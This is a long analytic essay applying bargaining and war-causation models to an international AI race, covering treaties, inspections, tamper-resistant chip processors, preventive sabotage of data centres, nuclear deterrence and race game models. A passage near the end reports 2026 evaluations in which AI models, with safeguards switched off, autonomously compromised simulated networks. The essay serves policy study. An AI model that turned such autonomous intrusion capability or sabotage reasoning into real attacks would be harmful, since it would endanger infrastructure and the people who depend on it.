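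The strongest statistical support that Powell cites comes from American state politics. A party that controls a legislature but expects to lose it soon has a reason to lock in its policies, even if this makes government less efficient. Rui de Figueiredo found that weak parties in this position were more likely to give governors a veto over individual spending items. Power could shift quickly in these legislatures because a swing of a few seats can change which party is in control. Powell admits that we can learn little from this evidence about settings with weaker institutions.

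The evidence from international politics is weaker. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but motives are hard to establish. Powell suspects that differences in economic growth usually change the military balance too slowly to cause war this way. If he is right, the theory explains few past wars, and its importance for AI depends on whether AI could change the balance much faster than economic growth has.

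## Can a treaty that limits AI itself prevent the power shift?

In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising state becomes stronger whatever the two sides agree. That is realistic when its strength comes from a growing population or economy. But a state gets better AI by buying chips, building data centres and training models, and it could agree not to do these things. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid power shifts have come from military investments rather than economic growth. If a treaty ruled out the investments that lead to stronger AI, the power shift might not happen.

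### Bargaining over the sources of power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory each year. Territory adds to military strength, so the division in one year determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next. A state that gives up land will be weaker when its opponent demands more. Powell gives the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example.

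Fearon found that the state under pressure never fights, provided that neither state enjoys gambling, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and military strength changes smoothly with territory. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each year, the state that makes the demands takes a slice of c(1 − δ)², the most it can take without making the other prefer to fight. With δ = 0.9 and a conflict cost of c = 2, the slice is 2 percent of the territory. If territory had no effect on strength, the same state could take 20 percent at once.

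If a little more territory brings a lot of strength, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one, but if it brings little, the two approach a roughly equal division and stay there.

War becomes possible again when strength changes in jumps. Suppose a river protects a state whose opponent would rather fight than accept the current division. Giving the opponent a small piece of land across the river might satisfy it for now, but it could conquer the rest from there and can't credibly promise not to, so the defender may prefer to fight immediately. The AI equivalent of crossing the river would be training a model that suddenly gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

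*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) lets states bargain over military capabilities separately from the territory in dispute. A rising state can then give up enough of its capabilities to reassure its opponent. Its promise to behave well later becomes credible because the state will be too weak to break it. War never happens in this model, however large the power shift would otherwise have been.

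Chadefaux's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. The treaty capped the fleets of five powers, and carrying it out meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Another example is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Germany's economy could still grow, but France would get early warning if Germany began to rearm. These cases show that states do bargain over power, but not that the states would otherwise have fought. Chadefaux also suggests that many more such bargains happen quietly, which is hard to test.

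Chadefaux also identified conditions under which the solution fails, and most of them could apply to AI:

- **Indivisible capabilities.** Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, such as a first nuclear weapon. A state may then be able to offer only too much or too little.
- **Capabilities that also produce income.** A data centre can earn money and train military models. Giving it up may cost a rising state more than it is willing to pay, especially if it cares less about the future than its opponent does.
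- **Third parties.** A leader that limited its AI to reassure one rival would also be weaker against any other state that kept going.
- **Domestic politics.** In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had signed a naval treaty that many right-wing politicians and the army considered a betrayal. A later government may also abandon what an earlier one agreed.

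### How much could a rival gain by breaking out?

A joint halt is a bargain over power of the kind Chadefaux describes, and it prevents a power shift as long as both sides comply. The remaining danger is breakout, in which a state resumes forbidden AI work, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before the other can respond.

Fearon's condition for a single power shift gives a rough limit on how large a breakout the leader can tolerate. Suppose again that the prize is worth 1 a year, δ is 0.9, and a conflict costs each side 2. The rival has a 40 percent chance of prevailing now and a chance of q₂ next year. The leader prefers to act now if

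0.9q₂ − 0.4 > 0.02,

which means that q₂ is above about 0.467. The leader therefore has to be able to detect a breakout and respond before the rival has gained about 7 percentage points.

This limit is generous because it assumes that the rival gives the leader all of this year's prize to keep it from acting, which a secretly cheating state would hardly do. If the leader instead receives its share under the treaty, the limit depends on the size of that share.

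| Leader's share of this year's prize | Highest chance the rival can reach before the leader prefers to act now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.467 |
| 80% | 0.444 |
| 60% | 0.422 |
| 40% | 0.400 |

With a 40 percent share, the leader does no better under the treaty than in a conflict, so it can't tolerate any gain by the rival. If halting early forces the leader to accept a smaller share, the treaty will also need better inspections to hold. Similarly, a rival with a small share has little reason to wait and risk a breakout by the leader.

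One period in the calculation is the time between the start of a breakout and the other side's response, here a year. If the response took a month, the leader could tolerate a gain of only about half a percentage point, even on the generous assumption, because a month of benefits makes up for less than a year of them. Faster inspections help only if a breakout takes time to pay off. A rival that must spend six months gathering chips and training a model has gained almost nothing after one month, so inspectors who find the work then are in time. If the rival only had to copy a finished model onto hidden chips, a month might be too long.

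### When can a treaty buy off a state that might arm?

If Debs and Monteiro are right, no state would attempt a breakout that its opponent was sure to see. But most models of arming, including two by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, assume that states can't fully observe each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can choose to be observed by letting inspectors in, and they ask why states so rarely do.

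In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring state offers a generous division of the prize in return for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it catches the other cheating. Suppose the prize is worth 10 in total, and that without a treaty there would be an arms race worth 5 to the leader and 4 to the rival. A treaty saves them 1, so that is the largest reward the leader can offer. By cheating for a year, the rival would pay 0.1 for a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough that raised its payoff from 4 to 9. After discounting, cheating is worth

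0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The rival loses its reward if it achieves the breakthrough, which everyone can see, or if inspectors catch a failed attempt. If τ is their chance of catching one, the expected loss is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ).

This is at least 0.8 only if τ is at least 0.86. Buying off the rival therefore requires inspections that would catch cheating in about six years out of seven. The inspections can be less reliable if the rival would find a breakthrough harder to achieve or would gain less from one, so a state that is already close to a breakthrough is the hardest to buy off.

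Coe and Vaynman found that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, some acceptable treaty would always exist, because the states could agree to inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was. They show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

### Why inspections can endanger the state that accepts them

Real inspectors learn other things too, such as where a state's defences are weak. If this helps the monitoring state enough, it would rather exploit the information than keep the treaty. In the example, the treaty leaves 9 to divide from next year on. The rival could get 4.4 by openly expelling the inspectors and arming, so the treaty can give the leader at most 4.6. An arms race that starts next year is worth 4.6 to the leader if its payoff is about 5.1 by then. The treaty therefore fails if inspections raise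 the leader's arms-race payoff from 5 to more than about 5.1. A treaty is possible only if inspections can stay within that limit and still catch 86 percent of failed attempts or slightly more.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors had to search palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the security service that protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was meanwhile trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

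The trade-off may also explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries kept to the limits. Checking an air force would have meant inspecting factories that could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

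States have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty, signed in 1987, allowed narrower inspections. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

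These cases support the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and a government may claim to be protecting military secrets when it has other motives. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own military had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. If some American and Chinese objections to AI inspections have similar motives, a treaty may be more achievable than the objections suggest.

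### Is AI too hard to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military versions look alike and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. A nuclear inspector can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an AI inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which would reveal far more. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections needed to catch cheating would expose too much for the inspected state to accept.

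This argument is strongest against a treaty that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would have to find large data centres and check how the chips were used, which is more like counting battleships. But the states would have to give up the civilian benefits of larger models, and inspectors might still learn valuable secrets.

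Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware, and design them to produce explanations of their decisions that humans can check. States outside the cartel would have to meet the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join to avoid losing government customers, much as American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

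The cartel would keep military AI visible without limiting frontier development, so it could not prevent a power shift from a more capable general-purpose model. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that it would work only if a secret advantage could not last long or become very large. They expect the leading states to reach major AI milestones at about the same time. If they are wrong, the cartel would fail when a treaty was most needed.

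### Chips that enforce the limits

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. A security processor attached to each AI chip might do the same job. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one that could prove to other states what the chip had been doing, or prevent it from doing forbidden work, without giving inspectors access to the models.

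Both sides would have to trust the processor, but each might suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design it together, or that each supply its own processor and the chip be disabled if the two processors give different results. Inspectors would monitor the factories, track finished chips and test random samples. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips.

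This would make a breakout that requires training a large model slower and easier to detect, because the cheating state would need many compromised or unregistered chips. It would do less to control existing models. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips could be enough to use a model in forbidden ways, and one might be enough to steal it. A state could also hoard ordinary chips before the new ones became compulsory. Even with the new processors, the treaty would need the threat of retaliation, which Aarne and Petrie expect to deter any cheating that inspectors detect.

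### Moving in small steps

Two states that don't trust each other could also limit AI in stages, each checking that the other has complied before going further. Cheating on a partial limit gains a state less, because the other is still developing AI. Suppose breaking out of a full halt would gain a state 12 percentage points before the other could respond. If the states divided the halt into six stages and cheating at any one gained only 2 points, a leader receiving 60 percent of the prize could tolerate it. Each stage would also give both sides a reason to protect the next one, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Fearon used in 1998 to model how states enforce agreements.

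Experimental evidence gives some support for keeping the shifts small. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which one side became stronger between the stages. The declining side started fewer wars when the shift was smaller.

Small steps also have a weakness. In Fearon's 1996 model, a state can't credibly threaten war over a very small violation, so a rival could cheat a little at a time. If cheating raised the rival's chance of prevailing by 2 percentage points a year, that chance would go from 40 to 60 percent in ten years without conflict ever becoming worthwhile for the leader. To prevent this, the leader needs responses as small as the violations, such as resuming a matching amount of its own work. And if AI capabilities arrive in jumps, it may be impossible to divide the dangerous part into stages, in which case the last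 stage would carry the same risk as a full halt.

### Promising not to dominate

If the states can't stop the power shift, the leader might try to make it less threatening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

In the earlier example, a leader that races on raises its chance of prevailing from 60 to 90 percent. The rival can get 2 by acting now and at most 1 by waiting, because it expects to receive nothing after this year. Suppose the rival instead sees a probability p that the leader will keep giving it 30 percent of the prize every year. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 2.7p, so the rival will wait if p is above about 37 percent. A promise of restraint can therefore prevent conflict even if the rival thinks the leader will probably break it. Patell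 and Guest similarly argue that a state needs less reassurance if it doubts that AI will ever make the leader dominant, or if it expects to catch up later.

The promise still has to be credible enough to reach that level. The leader could give itself more to lose by breaking it, for instance by staking its reputation on a public commitment. In the example, a leader that broke its promise would gain 3, so the penalty would have to be worth more than three years of the whole prize. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough when so much is at stake, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They call this the power shift problem. There is also a "type shift" problem, in which a restrained government might become more aggressive once it had overwhelming power, or might lose office to a more aggressive one.

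Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to dominate others. These come closest to Chadefaux's solution because they change what the leader can do instead of relying on its promises. The most effective versions may depend on technology that does not yet exist.

The rival can also make the leader's intentions easier to judge from its behaviour. According to *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that practises limited containment reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation. Cooperative gestures then become better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state has less reason to attack. This works only if the rising state's goals might be compatible with the declining state's.

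Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that rewards and reassurances work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. For example, a leader could share access to its models, and the rival would lose that access if it attacked. Mueller also mentions that the leader could, more drastically, leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that the rival could punish it for breaking its word. But a leader can't do this and also protect its data centres from sabotage.

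## Would AI shift power far enough and fast enough to block a treaty?

In Fearon's 1995 model, a coming power shift blocks a deal if δq₂ − q₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². To apply this to AI, we have to estimate how much a lead in AI would raise a state's chance of winning a conflict, how quickly, and how much a conflict would cost. Leaders' own estimates matter too, because leaders have to act before anyone knows the answers.

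In a 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to give its owner a sudden military advantage over a state with nuclear weapons.

### Why nuclear weapons may limit the shift

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Now its weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not noticeably helped it to coerce North Korea. Both would still be true if AI made the American economy several times larger.

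Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength largely decide the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the stakes. In the 1995 model's terms, the chance of prevailing depends heavily on resolve, and better AI would do little to change how much each state cares.

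To escape this situation, a state would need AI that could destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop every weapon launched in return. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The opponent could make the task harder by using decoys or by moving its weapons at random, since even a superintelligent AI cannot predict random choices made in private. A cyberattack might disable the opponent's command systems, but only temporarily, and states can isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks.

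A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that lost confidence in its missiles could hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the other country in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Concern about American missile defences already seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could intercept.

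Fearon acknowledges some of the argument's limits. AI could improve the targeting of ordinary weapons, which might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. If one state could find every intrusion into its own military systems while disabling its opponent's systems, it might have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. He also expects long delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and the weapon's use, because someone has to build the factories and train the troops.

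Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. This threatens both the leader and the rival, so it adds to the surplus from a treaty without shifting power between them. But controls would be hard to negotiate because the same research has great civilian value and is difficult to monitor.

### What high costs do to the condition

In the earlier example, if the leader halts alone, the rival's chance of prevailing rises from 40 to 70 percent. The left-hand side of the condition is then 0.23, above the threshold of 0.02 for a conflict that costs each side 2, so the power shift blocks a deal. If Fearon is right that AI brings little military advantage, the rival's chance might rise only to 45 percent. The left-hand side would then be 0.005, below the threshold, and a deal would be possible.

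A war between nuclear powers would also cost far more than 2. If it cost each side 30, three times the value of the whole prize, the threshold would be 0.30, and even the rise to 70 percent would no longer block a deal.

The formula understates the effect of high costs, because next year the leader could give in and get nothing rather than fight a ruinous war. The table allows for this.

| Cost of conflict to each side | Threshold for δq₂ − q₁ | Leader's payoff if it acts now | The most the leader can get by waiting |
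|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.30 | −24 | 1 |

The leader prefers to wait once a conflict would cost it more than 5, which is half the value of the prize.

High costs prevent a war, but they alone do not make the rival keep its promises. In the last two rows, the leader gets at most this year's prize and then nothing. This result is probably too pessimistic, because the rival would also lose 30 in a war and could not credibly threaten one to make the leader give up everything. Fearon similarly argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion over its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. But the leader would also struggle to make a credible threat of war over a breach of the treaty. Nuclear weapons may protect both states from conquest but leave them few credible ways to punish cheating.

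### Sabotage costs less than war

A state can try to stop its opponent's AI development without starting a war. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes among the possible methods. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines and researchers.

Nuclear weapons make sabotage dangerous only if it might escalate. Suppose an operation costs the rival 0.5, including any minor retaliation, and has a 5 percent chance of leading to a war that costs 30. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 2, the same as in the original example. If sabotage could settle the race as decisively as a war, the rival would still prefer sabotage to letting the leader race on.

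Most sabotage would only delay the leader. A one-year delay would let the rival bargain from its present strength for another year, which is worth at most 0.9 to it today. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below about 1.3 percent. The rival might therefore corrupt some training data or damage a power supply, but it would have little reason to bomb a data centre.

Mueller also considers large wars between great powers the easiest conflicts to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker expects to remain anonymous, though an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry may not help much either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI to destroy the leader's.

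Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, called "mutually assured AI malfunction". As *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. If every state expected this, none would gain much by trying, and the power shift might not happen, even without a treaty.

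The threat of preventive war is credible only if rivals would rather attack than let the leader build superintelligence. That is plausible if superintelligence would give the leader control over them, but much less so if Fearon is right that their nuclear weapons would still protect them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of such threats.

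### The case for a larger and faster shift

Miles Brundage expects much faster change than most other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume. He predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If a state believed that its opponent was about to build AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might strike first on incomplete information. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop a fairly stable form of deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

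Speed matters to Fearon's argument because states need time to take countermeasures. He writes that his conclusions do not depend critically on when advanced AI arrives, and this seems right for some of them. No state could rehearse a first strike, whether the technology arrived next year or in 2050. But a state cannot build new submarines or redesign its command systems in a few months. If a leader's chance of prevailing rose by 3 percentage points a month, and its rival needed a year to respond, the leader would gain 36 points in that time. In the original example, the rival would accept a gain of only about 9 points in a year.

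Superintelligence could also make the commitment problem worse than in any earlier arms race. A state that breaks an ordinary treaty may lose trade, allies and the trust of other governments. If superintelligence made one state stronger than all the others combined, the others could no longer impose such penalties. Even states that would welcome the technology itself might therefore consider war before that happened.

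Fearon objects to arguments that allow AI any ability the laws of physics permit. If AI could have any such ability, he argues, there would be no defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Even winning the race would not make sense, since no one could trust their own government with such power. His objection is a good reason to ask exactly how an AI would defeat hidden submarines or smuggled bombs, but it does not rule out that a superintelligence could find a way that people have overlooked.

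Even very fast progress might not produce a large gap between the two states. Brundage argues that AI companies are far from being able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. Other states would therefore stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. Vaynman and Volpe likewise expect only short gaps. The effect on a treaty depends on how much stronger one state becomes than the other, and that balance may not change if both advance together.

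### How false beliefs could start a conflict

According to Mueller, the AI race could cause a conflict only if it gave a state a motive to attack and the state's leaders decided that attacking was better than the alternatives. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe, so a state might attack to prevent a disarming first strike that its opponent could never have carried out.

In the earlier example, a rival unsure whether another year of racing would make the leader much stronger would act if it put the chance above about 44 percent. This threshold depends on the cost of conflict, as the table shows.

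| Cost of conflict to the rival | Belief needed before the rival acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 2.5 | 63% |
| 3 or more | The rival never acts |

A rival that would lose little by sabotaging the leader might do so on a suspicion it thought was probably wrong. If it would lose enough by acting, it would wait even if it were certain the suspicion was right, as long as the worst outcome of waiting is that it gets nothing.

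The rival might fear something much worse than getting nothing, such as the destruction of its state. If war would cost 30, the rival would start one to prevent that outcome only if it expected to lose more than 30 otherwise. If it thought the outcome had only a 50 percent chance of happening, the loss from it would have to be more than 60. High war costs are therefore much less effective at deterring leaders who fear for their survival than leaders who fear a bad bargain.

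Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival is already insecure. This advice is hard for the US government to follow, because AI companies have strong reasons to attract investment with bold predictions. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma, in which officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but convincing them might make a preventive attack more likely.

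Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Countries can count each other's missiles but cannot easily see progress in each other's software and data, so they tend to assume the worst. A quick race in which governments could observe each other's progress might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one. Gradual shifts are safer in Fearon's model, but a rising state can compensate its opponent for one only if both can see roughly how large it is. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks like a long estimate.

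Some beliefs would make China less likely to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to copy the technology and use it more effectively. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Either belief would give China more reason to spy on American laboratories than to sabotage them.

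A leader can influence whether its rival attacks by changing the rival's options. In the model, better protection for data centres lowers the rival's chance of success, a credible threat of retaliation raises its expected losses from attacking, and reassurance makes waiting more attractive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the American AI industry more resilient, whether or not the United States wins the race. Resilience threatens nobody, though backup facilities cost money.

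### Which side has more reason to attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined what would follow politically if AGI transformed the balance of power. They developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one.

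Fearon's model suggests one possible reason. A state with a monopoly is likely to win a conflict today, so it gains more by acting. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of winning now but expects this to fall to 50 percent once its rival catches up. If conflict costs 2, acting now is worth 7 and waiting is worth at most 3.7. The state would act even if conflict cost it nearly 8. A rival with a 40 percent chance of winning would not attack a racing leader if conflict cost it 3 or more.

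A leader that halts alone could be in a similar position, since it becomes the declining side. The danger of a lone halt may therefore come partly from the leader itself. Resuming development would usually harm the leader much less than attacking the rival would, but it might try sabotage if it still considered development too dangerous to resume.

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, so it is weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which costs less and is less likely to escalate.

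### What the cyber tests of 2026 measured

Researchers can measure how quickly AI models are improving at tasks with military uses, though not a state's chance of winning a conflict. Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests in which a model tries to take over a simulated computer network.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over this network without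 human help in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

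Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, also found rapid progress in a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real computer systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

These results support Brundage's view that important abilities can change within months, but they do not show how much power would shift between states. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the OpenAI models had their safeguards switched off, faced no security team, and got a head start from a setup error. Taking over a company's network is also very different from disabling nuclear forces whose command systems are isolated from outside networks. Even a successful intrusion into military systems might do only temporary damage, and the attacker would still have to take advantage of that damage before the other side recovered.

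The balance between attack and defence is equally uncertain. Fearon presumed that a leap in AI's ability to attack computer systems would bring a similar leap in its ability to defend them. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is less optimistic, and warns that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap, openly available models, so organisations that had fixed those weaknesses would have been much safer.

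The tests may matter more for sabotage than for war. If a model can break into a well-protected network for $168, a state could afford thousands of attempts on the companies that supply its opponent's data centres. Mueller notes that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even one that will probably fail. Cheaper attacks would reduce the direct cost of sabotage, but not the risk of it escalating into war.

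All the models in these results came from American companies. To estimate a power shift, researchers would also need to test the best Chinese models on the same networks, with human defenders present, and measure how many months behind they were. A rival that could match each new ability within three months would have much less to fear from the leader than one that needed two years.

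## What do game models built for AI races say about halting alone?

The models of Nash and Rubinstein take each side's fallback as given and derive a deal from it. For AI, the fallbacks are disputed, because people disagree about whether a leader without a treaty would do better to halt or to race. Several game models of AI races bear on this question. In all of them, racing is risky and a catastrophe would harm both sides.

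Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely.

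Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9. The rival can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, for a payoff of almost 0.6. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6, where the rival gets 0.3 whether or not it overtakes. In general, the highest safety level that keeps the rival from overtaking is the leader's lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the leader's safety level would be 0.2, and the chance of disaster 80 percent.

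A leader in this model can choose how careful to be, but it can't stop. Later models give states an option closer to a halt.

### A leader that pauses while its rival races

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this objection with a model in which each of two states either races or pauses. The result depends on four variables:

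- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe win. If C is 2, it would be twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technical uncertainty, σ, is how much the outcome depends on luck. If σ is close to 0, the state ahead almost always wins.

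Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a state that races wins, and none if a state that pauses wins. They derive the 15 percent from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys asked about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how much risk racing adds.

Racing also brings speed. The leader's chance of winning is

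1/(1 + exp(−g/σ)),

where g is Δ if both states make the same choice, Δ + 0.15 if only the leader races, and Δ − 0.15 if only the rival does.

In this example, the leader has a gap of 0.2, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 2. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

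When both race, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the leader pauses while the rival races, the leader wins 62 percent of the time. Catastrophe is then possible only if the rival wins, so the risk drops to just under 6 percent. The leader's payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.51 because the much lower risk outweighs its smaller chance of winning.

The rival, by contrast, has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, but a 38 percent chance if it races against a paused leader. For the rival, that gain makes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe worth taking. In this example, the leader pauses and the rival races, each regardless of what the other does.

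Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if the other state pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if the other state races. If q is the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the two conditions are

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))q − 1

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

In the example, q is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the rival.

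| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | At any C | C above 1.35 |
| Rival | C above 3.56 | C above 16.4 |

These thresholds produce three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. Both states race if C is below 1.35 ("Preemption"), only the leader pauses if C is between 1.35 and 3.56 ("Subversion"), and both pause if C is above 3.56 ("Safe Harmony"). At a C of 5, the rival would still race if the leader raced, but the leader pauses whatever the rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too. A leader's decision to pause alone therefore leads the rival to pause as well if the rival fears catastrophe enough.

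The fourth situation, "Trust", requires the two states to be more equal. If the gap is 0, a C above 1.59 is enough for each state to pause when the other pauses, but C must exceed 8.86 for it to pause when the other races. Between those values, if both are pausing or both are racing, neither gains by changing its choice alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

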